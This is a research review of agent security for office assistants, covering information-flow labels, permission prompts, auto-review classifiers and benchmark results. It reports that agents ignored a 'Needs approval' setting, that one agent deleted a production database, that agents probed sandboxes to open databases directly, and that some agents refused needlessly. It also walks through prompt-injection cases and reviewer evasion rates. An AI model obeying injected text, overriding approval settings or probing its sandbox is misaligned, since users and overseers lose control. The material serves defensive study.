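Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that checks only the domain can't apply the last three rules. To apply them, either the proxy has to decrypt the traffic or the harness has to check the request before it leaves. Checking in the harness is easier with a connector because its requests have named fields, such as the recipient of an email.

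OpenAI's parameter constraints limit what those fields can contain. An administrator can restrict the "to" field of an email action to addresses at the company's domain, allow the assistant to share files only with such addresses, or limit a GitHub action to the organisation's own code repositories. The model can read the constraints in advance and explain a refusal to the user, but they apply whatever the model does.

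An email rule like this would stop the invoice assistant from forwarding files to an unfamiliar outside address. It would also stop the department from answering suppliers unless the administrator added their domains, which might include a fraudulent supplier's. The GitHub rule may still let in untrusted text, because strangers can often comment on an organisation's public repositories. Restricting who receives a message also doesn't limit what it contains.

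*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that cover the content of a transfer as well as its destination. An agent starts with no network access. For each task, a policy authority outside the agent issues narrow, revocable grants, each naming the destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. The agent can't forge these grants, so they are much closer to Hardy's capabilities than to a switch in a settings menu.

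Tran and colleagues propose running a separate program, which they call a sidecar, beside each agent. It would check every request and allow it, refuse it, remove part of it or ask the user. Fixed rules would handle the clear cases, and a model would assess those that depend on context. In one of their examples, medical information may be appropriate for a health service but not for a restaurant booking. They provide a reference design but haven't tested it. They also leave open how precisely a grant should describe private information, so a grant for "invoice data" might still cover every invoice the company has.

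### Information-flow control

Checking the type of data requires knowing where it came from, even after a model has summarised or combined it. Information-flow control tracks the source with labels. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends assuming that an attacker's text, or a model's mistake, can trigger anything a user's prompt can. A fixed rule therefore checks the labels before the assistant acts.

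Microsoft researchers built one such design, called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe in detail. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the assistant derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the new labels follow from the old ones:

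- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), meaning only people who may read both.

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. Before a tool runs, the harness applies rules to these labels. The two basic ones are:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential action may run only if trusted data led to it.
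- **Permitted flow.** Data may go out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

The hidden instruction to send last year's invoices to an unfamiliar address fails both, because it comes from a supplier's text and the recipient isn't among the readers.

Applied simply, the first rule would stop most useful work. Once the model has read a single untrusted email, everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted, and the harness refuses all further consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If an employee asks for a summary of an invoice to go to a manager, the steps are roughly these:

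1. The assistant opens the invoice. FIDES stores the supplier's text in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. The quarantined model has no tools. FIDES stores its summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planning model requests a message to the manager, with the second variable as its text.
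4. The harness checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from the employee's request, so it inserts the summary and sends the message.

The hidden line can still spoil the summary, but it can't add a recipient. Some tasks depend on what a document contains, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. For these, the quarantined model can return only a yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to pass along instructions. The planning model can also open the variable and read everything, but it can then no longer take most consequential actions.

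CaMeL, a related design, separates the plan from the data more strictly. Its planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before seeing any results, and each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep memory between requests, points out that CaMeL allows finer rules than FIDES's labels do, but that its protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

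### Measured protection and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with 97 user requests and 36 attacker goals. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful injections against an undefended assistant, 21 against FIDES without its policy check, and none with the check. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes with the check, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they were not real breaches.

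The protection reduced the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Undefended | Labels and policy check only | FIDES with policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text reversed much of the drop in completed tasks that the policy check alone had caused, except in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks asked the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

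*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft paper, disputes the comparison with an undefended assistant because real products usually ask a person before taking consequential actions. In tests using o3-mini with nobody available to give approval, an ordinary assistant that had to ask before each consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for a successor called PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA's planning model is given the labels and rules, so it can look for a permitted route instead of attempting actions that will be refused.

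In a second benchmark, with simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, injections diverted the ordinary assistant in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks. But the tasks involved only posting a comment or an upvote, so the assistant never needed to read the untrusted text. An office assistant that handles invoices would find it harder to avoid reading such text.

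Tests of CaMeL also found strong protection, though its drawbacks varied. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in reruns with the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. By contrast, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL without such policies kept attack success to 0.2% in systems of several agents, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. The two studies used different attacks and agents, so administrators can't assume that either result will hold in their own installation.

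Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In their demonstration, one agent read job applications from a database, and another emailed a summary to a colleague. Text from the database reached the second agent as part of its instructions, so that agent treated the text as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their extended version passes data between agents separately from instructions and keeps the labels attached. It reduced attack success to 0.0% but completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

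*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to reduce how often a refused action stops a task. When it refuses an action, it looks for a permitted way to continue, such as removing secrets from the data or asking an authorised person about that one request. The team observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs, and the system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. The corresponding author works for Archestra, and the results depend on the policies the team wrote for the tests.

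The designs also use more computing. For assistants that operate a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL version and 29.6 times for a FIDES version, which sends the full history back to the planning model at every step. Tokens are the units of text for which suppliers usually charge.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, so developers can already use it. The release doesn't add labels to an assistant that a company has bought ready-made, and somebody still has to label the data correctly. FIDES also assumes that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so it wouldn't necessarily catch the malicious time server that got past AgentBound.

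Labels help least when the user wants the assistant to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an attack in which the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and this remained a problem for several independent designs. "Pay this invoice" is a milder version, because the bank details come from the supplier's PDF. A strict rule blocks the payment, while a loose one lets the assistant pay whichever account the PDF lists. If the assistant takes the account number from the company's own supplier records instead, the strict rule can allow the payment, and a changed number in the PDF has no effect.

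## Deciding who approves an action, and when

A label rule can block every payment or allow every payment, but an accounts department wants some to go through and others to wait. Somebody has to make that decision, either in advance or when the assistant makes the request. Four arrangements are common:

- **Fixed rule.** An administrator decides once for everyone, for example that the assistant may never pay an account missing from the supplier records.
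- **Standing choice.** An employee decides once for a kind of action, for example by clicking "Always allow" for email drafts.
- **Prompt.** The harness pauses before each action, and the employee allows or refuses it.
- **Automatic review.** A second model judges the request and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the employee.

| | Predictability | Workload | Effect of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
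| Fixed rule | High, if code enforces it | The administrator writes the rule and handles exceptions | It repeats for every user until someone changes the rule |
| Standing choice | High, if the employee remembers making it | One decision for each kind of action | It repeats for that employee, often unnoticed |
| Prompt | Depends on the employee's attention | A decision for every action | Usually one action, though it may be irreversible |
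| Automatic review | Lower, because a model may judge similar requests differently | Little for the employee | One action, but the same blind spot can affect every user |

### Prompts and hidden reviewers in current products

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared research designs with commercial products. They reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. In late May and early June 2026, they also tested five commercial assistants: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They gave each assistant tasks under every available setting, then withdrew any permissions they had granted and checked whether the assistant still had access.

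Twelve of the 21 research systems try to save users work. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five predict the right policy from the task. The system in Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicts a user's decisions from earlier ones. Twelve systems, including some of those that save users work, rely on ordinary code or the user for enforcement instead of a model. But none of the 21 combines little user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement without a model.

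The products did worse on all three counts. They mostly offered either frequent prompts or review by a model that users could barely see or control. In chat, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail freely.

In the Claude chatbot, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". When "Needs approval" was selected for email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Claude's explanation was that the user's prompt implied permission. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but an employee who chooses "Needs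 approval" expects to be asked first, and no other setting would have guaranteed that.

Cowork asked for access to a folder, but the researchers could not take that access back. New sessions started without it, while old sessions stayed in the app's history and regained it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to revoke access permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or remove the app. Codex was more open about its automatic review, which was off by default and had its own setting. When turned on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have a model review file edits while approving emails personally.

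Some of this has changed. OpenAI's documentation now lists permission levels that let ChatGPT carry out some connector actions without asking. A 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic says the check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another route. The announcement identifies the reviewer but doesn't mention the "Needs approval" setting or Cowork's old folder permissions, so administrators should test both in the version their staff use.

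### How carefully people read prompts

Permission prompts protect a company only if employees read them. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they consider a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

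In a more direct test, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee would. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. The decline during sessions fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests, but it may also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

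Users' own accounts also suggest that many don't read permission requests carefully. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they did. Of the 16 users of AI agents questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

When users turn off approval prompts out of impatience, the assistant keeps that permission for later actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

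A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, because the harness can run a command without asking if its effects stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. In Conleash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, the "Always Allow" button covers only requests within a defined boundary instead of everything the tool can do. Participants used the button more than they did with ordinary tool-wide permissions, but each click permitted less.

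### Standing rules that keep asking

If people tire of prompts, letting them set their own rules in advance might work better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

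One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant for a decision. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Model review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
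| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst, largely because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved 133 of 199. Some of these were harmless, such as calling the airport, which all 31 participants who had the choice allowed. But 17 of 29 also let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that was asked to approve every action.

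Yan can't explain why people with their own rules approved more. The difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the second and third was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

The second group's result matters for any product in which a model refers doubtful requests to a person. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

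*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing such designs without recruiting people for each test. It combines an assistant that can run with different permission designs and a tool that evaluates those designs automatically. The team built six "permission assistants", which give users different roles, and tested them in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, which are programs that stand in for users.

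No design was best everywhere. User input could significantly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding, but the results also depended on whether the simulated user behaved realistically, for example by getting tired of prompts. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, but as Yan notes, the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Synthetic responders make it easy to compare many designs, but they can't show how real employees would behave, so *Janus* is better evidence of the designs' weaknesses than of how often those weaknesses would cause harm.

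### How often automatic review is wrong

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts the assistant's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The published error rates for this kind of review come from quite different tests:

| What the reviewer faced | Share that got through | Who produced the figure |
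|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | Anthropic, as cited by Wu, Chen and colleagues |
| The dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks designed to get past it, after improvements | 7% | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
| Prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode | 0% | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic |
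| The same injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic |

In the tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through. People had refused only six of those 116, so the other 110 would have gone through even with human approval as a second check. The announcement gives no rate for harmless commands blocked by mistake, so the study doesn't show how much useful work auto mode prevented.

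The results in the last two rows depend on the assistant's model as well as the reviewer, because a model may ignore an injected instruction before any review. With permission checks off, the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so auto mode had little left to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode to 5.83% with Auto-review, though those modes may differ in more than the reviewer. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

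Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

Ambiguous requests are a known weakness of automated permission systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or the classifier has too little information about the environment, and recommends using auto mode in isolated environments. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. According to Yan, this benchmark showed that automated permission systems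 missed some cases they should have referred to the user.

A reviewer can also fail because the danger isn't in the text it reads. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a command that normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes, so the same command can erase the source code in another project. Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to keep the result:

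1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the assistant works. The container has no outside network access.
2. It runs the command and holds back the output.
3. It compiles a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any reading of protected files, such as stored passwords.
4. A reviewing model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the assistant why.

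The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command started a tool that destroyed a file. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of them, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of cases with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2%.

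The researchers built the first benchmark themselves and ran each task once. Their version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its score doesn't measure Anthropic's own service. Caper also depends on being able to undo what it has tried, so payments and emails still need a decision beforehand.

### Settings that employees can't loosen

An employee who can edit a rule can also remove it, perhaps because they are tired of approval prompts. Managed settings address this by letting an administrator configure an assistant for the whole organisation. In Claude Code, `defaultMode` sets the mode in which sessions start, and `disableAutoMode` turns off automatic review. Garner Health, for example, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

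The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, explains that a mode chosen on the command line overrides the default in a settings file. An administrator who wants a person to approve actions should therefore disable auto mode as well as change the default. Bypass mode, which skips ordinary prompts, needs a separate restriction.

Auto mode also has "hard deny" rules for actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation. Administrators can add their own. But Anthropic notes that users can still perform such an action by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. Claude Code also has firmer deny rules, which the application itself enforces. These cover tools, commands, file paths, domains and MCP servers.

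A project's files are another risk, because an outsider may have written them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's settings can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode. If they request bypass mode, the session starts with manual approval. If they request auto mode, Claude Code ignores the request and uses its built-in default, even if the employee has chosen something else. That default has been auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. If the handbook is right about this fallback and the default, a project file could still move an employee from manual approval to auto mode, which is another reason to disable auto mode centrally where a person must approve actions.

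Codex also combines approval modes and fixed policies with an operating-system sandbox, but it has its own managed settings. An organisation that uses both Codex and Claude Code therefore has to write the same rule twice and check that both products apply it the same way.

### Taking permissions back

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of 21 research and commercial systems, found that 16 let users configure an agent's permissions, but that these permissions usually only grow. It gives the example of Replit, a coding service whose agent deleted a production database in July 2025 during a routine development task.

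Only six of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Most of the commercial products did better on this point, with Cowork's folder access as the main exception.

Withdrawing one permission may also achieve nothing if another covers the same access. The access-control system for agents presented in *AC4A* (2026) leaves users to manage such overlaps. In the accounts department, an employee might first grant the assistant access to Invoices and later to all of Documents, which contains Invoices. Removing the first grant changes nothing while the second remains. After a withdrawal, an administrator should check what the assistant can still open, because the list of permissions alone may be misleading.

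Permissions that expire don't depend on anyone remembering to remove them. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues time-limited permissions for each part of a task and withdraws them as soon as that part ends. If the assistant needed the supplier records to check an account number, it would lose access to them before it drafted the reply. An instruction hidden in a later email could then no longer get the assistant to open those records. Expiry doesn't protect the records during the check, and the assistant may keep what it has read in its context or memory.

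### Which decisions need a person

A fixed rule suits requests that should always get the same answer. For example, the invoice assistant never needs the payroll, so asking an employee to approve access only creates a chance of a wrong answer. Rules also suit actions where a single mistaken approval would do serious harm, if the administrator can describe those actions exactly.

A person has to make the decision if the right answer depends on something the system doesn't know. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. The same problem arises at work when a supplier's invoice lists new bank details. The approval prompt can only show what is on the invoice, so the employee should phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records before approving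 the change.

| Request in the accounts department | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open the Payroll folder | Fixed rule: refuse | The task never requires it |
| Send a file to an address outside the approved list | Fixed rule: refuse | Nobody can recall the file |
| Change the assistant's own permissions | Fixed rule: refuse | The assistant could otherwise remove its limits |
| Rename or sort copies of invoices in a sandbox | Fixed rule: allow, or automatic review | Someone can undo a mistake |
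| Run an unfamiliar script in a sandbox | Automatic review, preferably of its effects | Few employees can judge the command |
| Accept a supplier's new bank details | A person, after a phone call | The invoice can't confirm its own details |
| Renew a contract or make an unusual payment | A person with authority to spend | It depends on what the company wants |

The employee who gave the assistant the task may not be the right person to make the last two decisions. Many companies already require a second person to approve a large payment, and having an assistant prepare the payment is no reason to drop that requirement.

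The number of approval prompts matters as much as who answers them. Suppose the assistant handles 40 invoices a day, and for each one it opens the file, checks the supplier's record and prepares a payment. A prompt for each action would mean 120 prompts a day, and after 50 prompts Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. If fixed rules cover the first two actions and the assistant takes account numbers only from the supplier records, a manager can approve the day's payments as one list, with new bank details and unusual amounts at the top. The payment system should then accept only the payments on that list, exactly as approved, so that nothing the assistant reads later can change an amount or a recipient.

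## Evidence on how configuration changes the risk

An administrator who removes an assistant's shell access and requires a manager to approve its payments expects fewer attacks to succeed and less damage from those that do. Researchers have to test the same assistant with and without one of these changes to measure its effect. They should keep the model, harness version, tasks and attacks the same and change only one permission. In the accounts department, for example, a researcher could run configuration B, which can only read the Invoices folder, on 200 poisoned invoices, then turn on web browsing and run the same 200 again.

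Other differences can easily distort a comparison of configurations. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' tool calls, describes tests that use the same model version, attacks, limits on tool calls and output length, and retry rules. More retries, for instance, may give an attack more chances to work. Models can also respond differently to the same text each time, so researchers should repeat each test. They also have to count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, because an assistant that can't do anything will pass every security test.

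| What changes between the runs | What a difference in the results can show |
|---|---|
| One tool or permission | The effect of that tool or permission |
| A safeguard, with the same tools | The effect of that safeguard |
| The whole harness, with the same model | The combined effect of everything that differs between the harnesses |
| The product, often including its model | Which product did worse, but not why |
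| Nothing that researchers control, as in a survey | How many people report a problem |

The types of studies in the upper rows provide better evidence about configuration than those in the lower rows, even when the upper-row studies are much smaller.

### Removing tools from the same model

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) comes close to the ideal comparison. The researchers gave several models the same 200 tasks, with tools from two areas of work, although the assistant was authorised for only one of them. They tested each model under three conditions:

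- The model saw all the tools and received no guidance.
- The model saw all the tools, along with an instruction that named the permitted ones and forbade the rest.
- A proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list.

Every model still chose a forbidden tool in some tasks with the instruction, but none did in any task with the proxy. In one failure, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an analytics assistant, selected the payment tool when prompted to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund.

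The zero follows from the design, because a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list. It confirms that the proxy worked, but it doesn't measure misuse of the remaining tools. An assistant that loses its email tool but keeps a shell may still be able to send email with a command.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) predicts that if an assistant lacks the tool an attacker needs when it reads an email containing malicious instructions, the attack will fail however cleverly those instructions are worded. The paper's system chooses which tools to offer the assistant at each step. Because a system could get a perfect security score by removing every tool, the paper's 182 test tasks also check whether it removes too many. Some tasks need a high-risk tool, which the system must supply once someone has authorised it.

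*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the same model but divides its tools between two agents. The agent that reads incoming email can't send email. In the full design, the agent that acts receives only fields such as the sender, the subject and a summary, so it never sees the original message.

The researchers ran 22,899 attacks against a single agent that had all the tools, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then used only those 649 to compare the designs. Two still succeeded after the researchers split the tools, and none succeeded against the full design.

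The paper describes the split alone as a 323-fold improvement. That figure starts from a success rate of 100% because the researchers had kept only the 649 attacks that worked. Some of these might have failed on a second attempt against the unchanged agent, which would make the split look better than it is. A result of zero in 649 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 649 successful attacks to two.

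Two much smaller tests also changed only the restrictions. AgentBound tested an attempted theft of an SSH key, and Microsoft compared protections on a SharePoint file.

### Adding a safeguard and leaving the tools in place

Many safeguards are meant to stop an assistant from misusing its tools without taking any away. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests several of them on agents that help run computer networks. In these tests, the attacker's text is in the operational material the agent reads. Three models together faced about 240 attack cases under each condition.

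| Safeguard | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.50% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.63% |
| Self-Reminder, which prompts the model to act safely | 21.67% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 18.33% |
| A second pass by a model, without the untrusted material | 10.00% |

Chance could account for the differences among the three prompt-based safeguards, but not for the drop from 82.50%. Under attack, the agents also did what the operator wanted more often, taking a useful action in 16.67% of cases without a safeguard and 84.58% with the second pass. These figures come only from attacked cases, so they don't measure how much the safeguards disrupt ordinary work. Office assistants may also respond differently, since managing a network involves different tools and kinds of text.

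The second pass still let one in ten attacks through. FIDES's label rules stopped every injection in its own tests, but they also blocked some legitimate tasks.

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested an approval layer that checks each tool call against a list of safe operations and a set of known dangerous patterns, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. They ran 47 attack scenarios through OpenClaw with each of six models, first without the layer and then with it.

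| Model | Blocked without the layer | Newly blocked by the layer | Combined, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 4 | 43 (91.5%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 2 | 34 (72.3%) |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 | 8 | 31 (65.9%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 2 | 15 (31.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 1 | 12 (25.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 1 | 9 (19.1%) |

Across all six models, the layer raised the number of blocked attacks from 126 to 144 out of 282. The method probably overstates this modest gain, because it adds the layer's new blocks to those from the earlier run. The combined figure therefore can't fall, even if a model carries out something it refused the first time. GPT 5.3 Codex behaved differently between the two runs in one injection scenario.

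The researchers also leave tests with human operators to future work, so their result assumes that a held command doesn't go ahead. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, so the same layer might achieve much less in a busy office.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared permission settings in coding harnesses. Its attacks achieved all 13 objectives with unrestricted execution, and also with automatic review on the harnesses that offered it.

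### The same models in different harnesses

A harness can affect the risk even when permissions stay the same. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compares agents that decide each step as they go with agents that write a plan first. Each of four models faced 500 attacks in each mode. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against the step-by-step agents and 79.05% against the planners, though DeepSeek-v3 didn't follow this pattern. A plan seems to help an agent notice that an injected request isn't part of its task.

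The largest comparison of complete harnesses is *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, April 2026), which tested six models in four harnesses on 44 tasks, for a total of 7,224 trials. The tasks used working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. In 24 of the tasks, the assistant could do serious harm, for example by forwarding confidential figures, deleting protected email or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The unsafe-action rate is the share of trials on those 24 tasks that ended in such harm.

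The researchers also varied two kinds of guidance. "Skills" explain how to use each service, and a "meta prompt" gives ten general rules, five of them about safety. With both switched on, the same models had these unsafe-action rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | In OpenClaw | In another harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% (11–35) | Gemini CLI: 33% (21–47) |
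| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% (3–27) | Claude Code: 13% (2–26) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% (8–40) | Claude Code: 23% (8–38) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% (0–15) | Codex: 10% (2–20) |
| GLM-5 | 23% (10–38) | Claude Code: 21% (9–36) |

The harness made almost no difference for four of the five models, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate one. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acted unsafely in 18% of trials in OpenClaw (interval 11–27%) and 48% in Gemini CLI (34–63%) when it had skills but no meta prompt. It completed a similar share of ordinary tasks in both harnesses.

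Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the source code. OpenClaw refused all but six commands by default. Gemini CLI relied more on a model-based safety checker and allowed every action if the checker was off or failed to start. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the harnesses differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't change this one behaviour and repeat the test. They acknowledge that they never systematically varied sandboxing or permission scope. Administrators should still find out what happens when a product's safety check fails.

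The guidance made a larger difference than most changes of harness. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code:

| Guidance | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Skills only | 56% | 21% |
| Meta prompt only | 59% | 15% |
| Both | 61% | 13% |

The assistant could reach the same services in every row. Without guidance, it was safe mainly because it didn't know how to use them. Once it had instructions, it did more useful work and more harm. An administrator who tests a new assistant before anyone has set it up properly may therefore underestimate the harm it could do later.

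The safety rules didn't help consistently. In OpenClaw, adding the meta prompt to the skills raised Sonnet's unsafe-action rate from 9% to 13%, although a difference that small may be due to chance. In Claude Code, Sonnet once identified a legal instruction not to amend contracts yet, but misclassified it as an injected command. The meta prompt included a rule to ignore such commands, so Sonnet changed all five contracts.

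Some low unsafe-action rates also reflect refusals rather than good judgement. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate in OpenClaw, but it refused 39 runs there after receiving a warning that authentication was disabled. In Codex, it continued after receiving the same warning.

### Sandboxes that held and sandboxes that didn't

No agent bypassed the sandbox in any of the 7,224 ClawsBench trials, although agents did try. In a typical sequence, without any instruction from an attacker, an agent found the addresses of the services, tried to open a database directly with a tool that wasn't installed, and tried again through Python. The operating system blocked that attempt, and the agent went back to the permitted route and usually finished its task.

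The number of attempts depended heavily on the harness. Li and colleagues counted 1,471 direct calls to local services by GPT-5.4 in Codex and 25 in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 377 in OpenClaw and none in Claude Code. The attempts to open the databases failed because of file permissions, a restricted account and the missing database tool.

The researchers didn't remove these barriers for comparison, so the zero doesn't show how many attempts would otherwise have succeeded. Most trials didn't test the barriers because the agents were doing office work. A skilled attacker might find a flaw that an assistant looking for a shortcut would miss.

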